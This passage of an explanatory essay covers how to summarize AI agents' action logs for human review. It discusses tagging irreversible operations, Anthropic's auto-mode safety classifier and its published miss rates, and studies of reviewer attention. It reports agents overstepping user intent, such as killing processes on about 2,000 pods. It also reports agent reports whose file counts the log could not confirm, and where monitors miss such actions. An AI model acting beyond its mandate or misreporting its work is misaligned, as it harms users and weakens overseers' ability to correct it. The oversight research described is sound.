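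A summary should count the things affected, not the events, because a single command can delete thousands of files. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes on roughly 2,000 pods (small units of software running on a cluster of computers). The label "stopped a process" would have been true but would have left out the scale. The summarizer should take the count from the system, not from the agent. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* gives "modified 39 files" as an example of a count in an agent's report that the log couldn't confirm.

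Some actions, such as saving a file, have the same effect whether done once or ten times, but payments don't. When the items in a group differ, it helps to apply Kang and colleagues' rule that a sequence is only as reversible as its least reversible part. If 2,142 of the deleted files were temporary and one was a signed contract, the row should name the contract.

A run with *t* tagged operations produces at most 2*t* + 1 rows, because there can be one stretch of routine work before the first operation, one after the last, and one between each consecutive pair. The number of rows therefore depends on the tagging rules and the kind of work. In a large collection of coding sessions, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* found that only 0.3% of 355,942 actions matched a short list of irreversible commands, or about one for every five sessions. Waghmare and Sufi applied much broader rules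 to recorded runs of agents doing jobs such as customer service. Those rules would have required approval for 1,904 of the 8,761 actions in harmless runs, or 22%. At that rate, a run of 55 events would contain about 12 tagged events and could need 25 rows.

### The Q3 report in four rows

| Operation | Hard to undo? | Reaches outside? | Money, access or people? | Row in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
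| Found and opened the report (1–4) | No | No | No | Prepared the report (1–12) |
| Corrected a figure (5–9) | No | No | No | *same row* |
| Exported a PDF (10–12) | No | No | No | *same row* |
| Set sharing to anyone with the link (13–14) | Yes, once someone opens it | Yes | Yes | Set sharing to anyone with the link (13–14) |
| Emailed the client (15–18) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Emailed the client (15–18) |
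| Deleted earlier drafts (19–20) | Possibly | No | Possibly | Deleted earlier drafts (19–20) |

The summary has four rows, and a reviewer can see both the sharing change and the deletion without opening anything. But they can't see the corrected figure, because it is grouped under "Prepared the report".

That is the right place for it by the three questions, because the agent edited an internal file and anyone could type the old number back in. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades finance agents' actions in twelve classes. It also marks internal writes as reversible, and it marks moving funds and changing permissions as irreversible.

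An accountant would still call the merge an error. The revenue edit is material because a different figure could change what the client decides, yet the summary puts it under the same heading as typing a search and choosing a file format. The edit was easy to reverse when the agent saved it at event 9, but after event 18 the client had the number, and changing the file would no longer be enough.

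Delays like this are common. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) examined failed runs by agents operating a computer and found a median of 17 actions between the original mistake and the point where it became evident. Of the errors that surfaced, 60% did so only at the final action.

The summarizer can reconsider earlier boundaries in a second pass. Whenever something leaves the working environment, the summarizer looks back for changes the agent made to that item and tags them too. In the example, giving the correction its own row adds two rows because it also separates the search from the export, which results in the six-row reference. That's acceptable in a short run, but in a long one it may be better to keep the merged row and write "Prepared the report and changed its revenue figure".

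A fourth question, whether the user asked for the action, would also catch the correction. The user asked the agent only to send the report, so the correction, the sharing change and the deletion would all get tags. But this question is hard to answer with software.

### Why the action alone is not enough

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether each action may go ahead. The classifier does not write summaries, but it has to recognize many of the same dangers that a summarizer does.

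Anthropic tells the classifier to judge a command by its real effect rather than its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Even the full text of a command may not be enough to judge its effect. A push, which copies code to another repository, may be routine if the destination is the team's private repository but a leak if it is public, so Anthropic has the classifier check the destination. A hard reset can discard uncommitted work, so the classifier first receives the repository's current status, which shows what would be lost.

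Everyday software has the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to reopen them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and all three lost text from a richer editor. A summarizer therefore can't class every "closed a tab" as reversible or every one as irreversible. Whether an action can be undone also depends on when someone tries to undo it. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a message that the sender can retract for only two minutes and an order that is easy to cancel until it ships.

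Earlier events can also change what an action means. One of Waghmare and Sufi's rules treats any action that could send data out as irreversible once the agent has read some data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested it on 29 recorded attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. It flagged all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes flagged 18, and it added only nine approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

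Labels supplied by a tool's maker are not a reliable way to tell which actions need their own step. Many agents reach other software through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. The classes implied by these marks differed from Waghmare and Sufi's own classes for 118 of 481 tools. However, their classes are drafts, and when one of them reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, the draft and reviewed classes matched in only 75 of 148 cases.

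A tagger needs a record of what happened, but it may work better without the agent's explanation of why. Anthropic withholds Claude's messages from its classifier for spotting actions that go too far, so that Claude's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. It also withholds the output of commands, and found that including both made the classifier less accurate. This works for typed commands, which are informative by themselves. For agents that click, *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector did worst when given only the actions. Adding screenshots helped, and adding a short description of what each earlier action had changed helped more. A separate summarizing model wrote the descriptions, and the detector didn't use the agent's reasoning.

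### How often a classifier gets it wrong

Anthropic has also graded past sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and an irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking all of a firm's source code, scores 10. A summarizer could use a similar scale and give a separate row to any action above a chosen score. But a scale based on damaged systems and leaked data might give the revenue figure a low score.

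Anthropic has published several measurements of how often the classifier misses something it should block:

| What the classifier faced | Share missed | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | The commands were clearly dangerous |
| Synthetic attacks made with Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% | They were built to find weak points |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | The sample is small and the version older |
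| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% | They covered only one kind of harm, and the version is older |

In the first test, auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the human testers stopped 13.6%. In the second, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. This supports the argument that the action alone isn't enough. Anthropic cautions against expecting a 7% miss rate in real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

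The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to a summarizer because it comes from agents doing real work, but it may be too pessimistic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. A summarizer doesn't have to determine whether the user approved an action, because it can show the action in its own row and let the reviewer decide.

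A summarizer can also tolerate more false alarms, because a needless tag adds rows instead of stopping the agent. Auto mode's classifier starts with a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower reasoning stage then checks whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the slower stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. At the quick filter's false-alarm rate, a run of 55 events would get about five needless tags and up to ten extra rows.

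In the invented model of a reviewer's attention, the four-row version needs software that recognizes at least 93% of bad operations. The full classifier would fall short of that threshold, and the quick filter would roughly meet it. For the longer run, recognizing about half is enough, so either would work. The comparison is rough because the actions auto mode should block are not exactly the ones a reviewer should see.

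### What happens when the tags are wrong

If the summarizer fails to tag the deletion, it goes back into a row with other work, and the summary is under-segmented again. The summary may be more misleading than before, because the sharing change still has its own row and the list looks complete.

The mammogram research mentioned earlier points to the same danger. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had students search for rare simulated cancers using text messages beside the image instead of marks on it. The students still relied on the software too much, but they missed fewer cancers when the message was definite and appeared only for suspected cancers than when every image had a message.

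That finding is a reason to be cautious about labels such as "Prepared the report (nothing deleted, shared or sent)". In the headline experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, it helped to tell people what the software had checked. In the mammogram experiments, a mistaken "cancer absent" seems to have done more harm than saying nothing. Both results make sense if true assurances help and false ones do harm, so a summarizer should give an assurance only about things it can establish from the log with very few mistakes.

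A general disclaimer probably won't solve the problem. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, gave some untrained volunteers a strong warning that the detection software could mislead them. The warning reduced misses when half the images contained a target, but when only a tenth did, it reduced false alarms and not misses. Harmful operations probably make up less than a tenth of an agent's log.

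Tagging too many actions brings back the long list and the fatigue it causes. In the 2024 tests by Zhang and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 rated clearing an already empty calculator history as having significant impact. Newer models should do better, but any detector will have a larger share of false flags when the actions it looks for are rare. The best version of the detector built by Ning and colleagues found 76.8% of the actions that strayed from the user's task, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. But 44% of the actions in their benchmark had strayed. If only one in 100 had, about nine in ten flags would be false at the same error rates.

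### The test that is lacking

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the one that would settle some of this. Its 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

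The study measured detection, time and confidence, but it didn't vary step boundaries. The comparison suggested earlier could do so by showing one group of reviewers a deletion in its own row and another group the same deletion in a merged row. It could also include errors of different severity, such as a search in the wrong folder, a wrong revenue figure and the deletion of files the user needed. A third group could see each error split over several rows. Some runs should contain no error, to measure how often reviewers object to correct work.

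In Dissanayake and colleagues' results, success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, which suggests that every planted error has to appear in every version of the summary. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Order therefore matters too, and it would be safer to show each reviewer only one error.

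The Q3 report would be a poor test of whether merging routine work helps people notice the deletion. In the invented model, cutting the summary from six rows to four raises the chance that a reviewer catches the deletion from 0.50 to 0.53, and detecting that difference would take about 4,000 reviewers per group. For a longer run, cutting the summary from 30 rows to 10 raises the chance from 0.24 to 0.44, and about 85 reviewers per group would be enough.

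Another comparison would measure the harm done by a missed tag. Two groups would see the deletion hidden in the same merged row, under the same label. The first group's list would give the other consequential actions their own rows, while the second group's rows would all be equally coarse. If the first group opened the merged row less often, selective tagging would have a drawback that the invented model leaves out.
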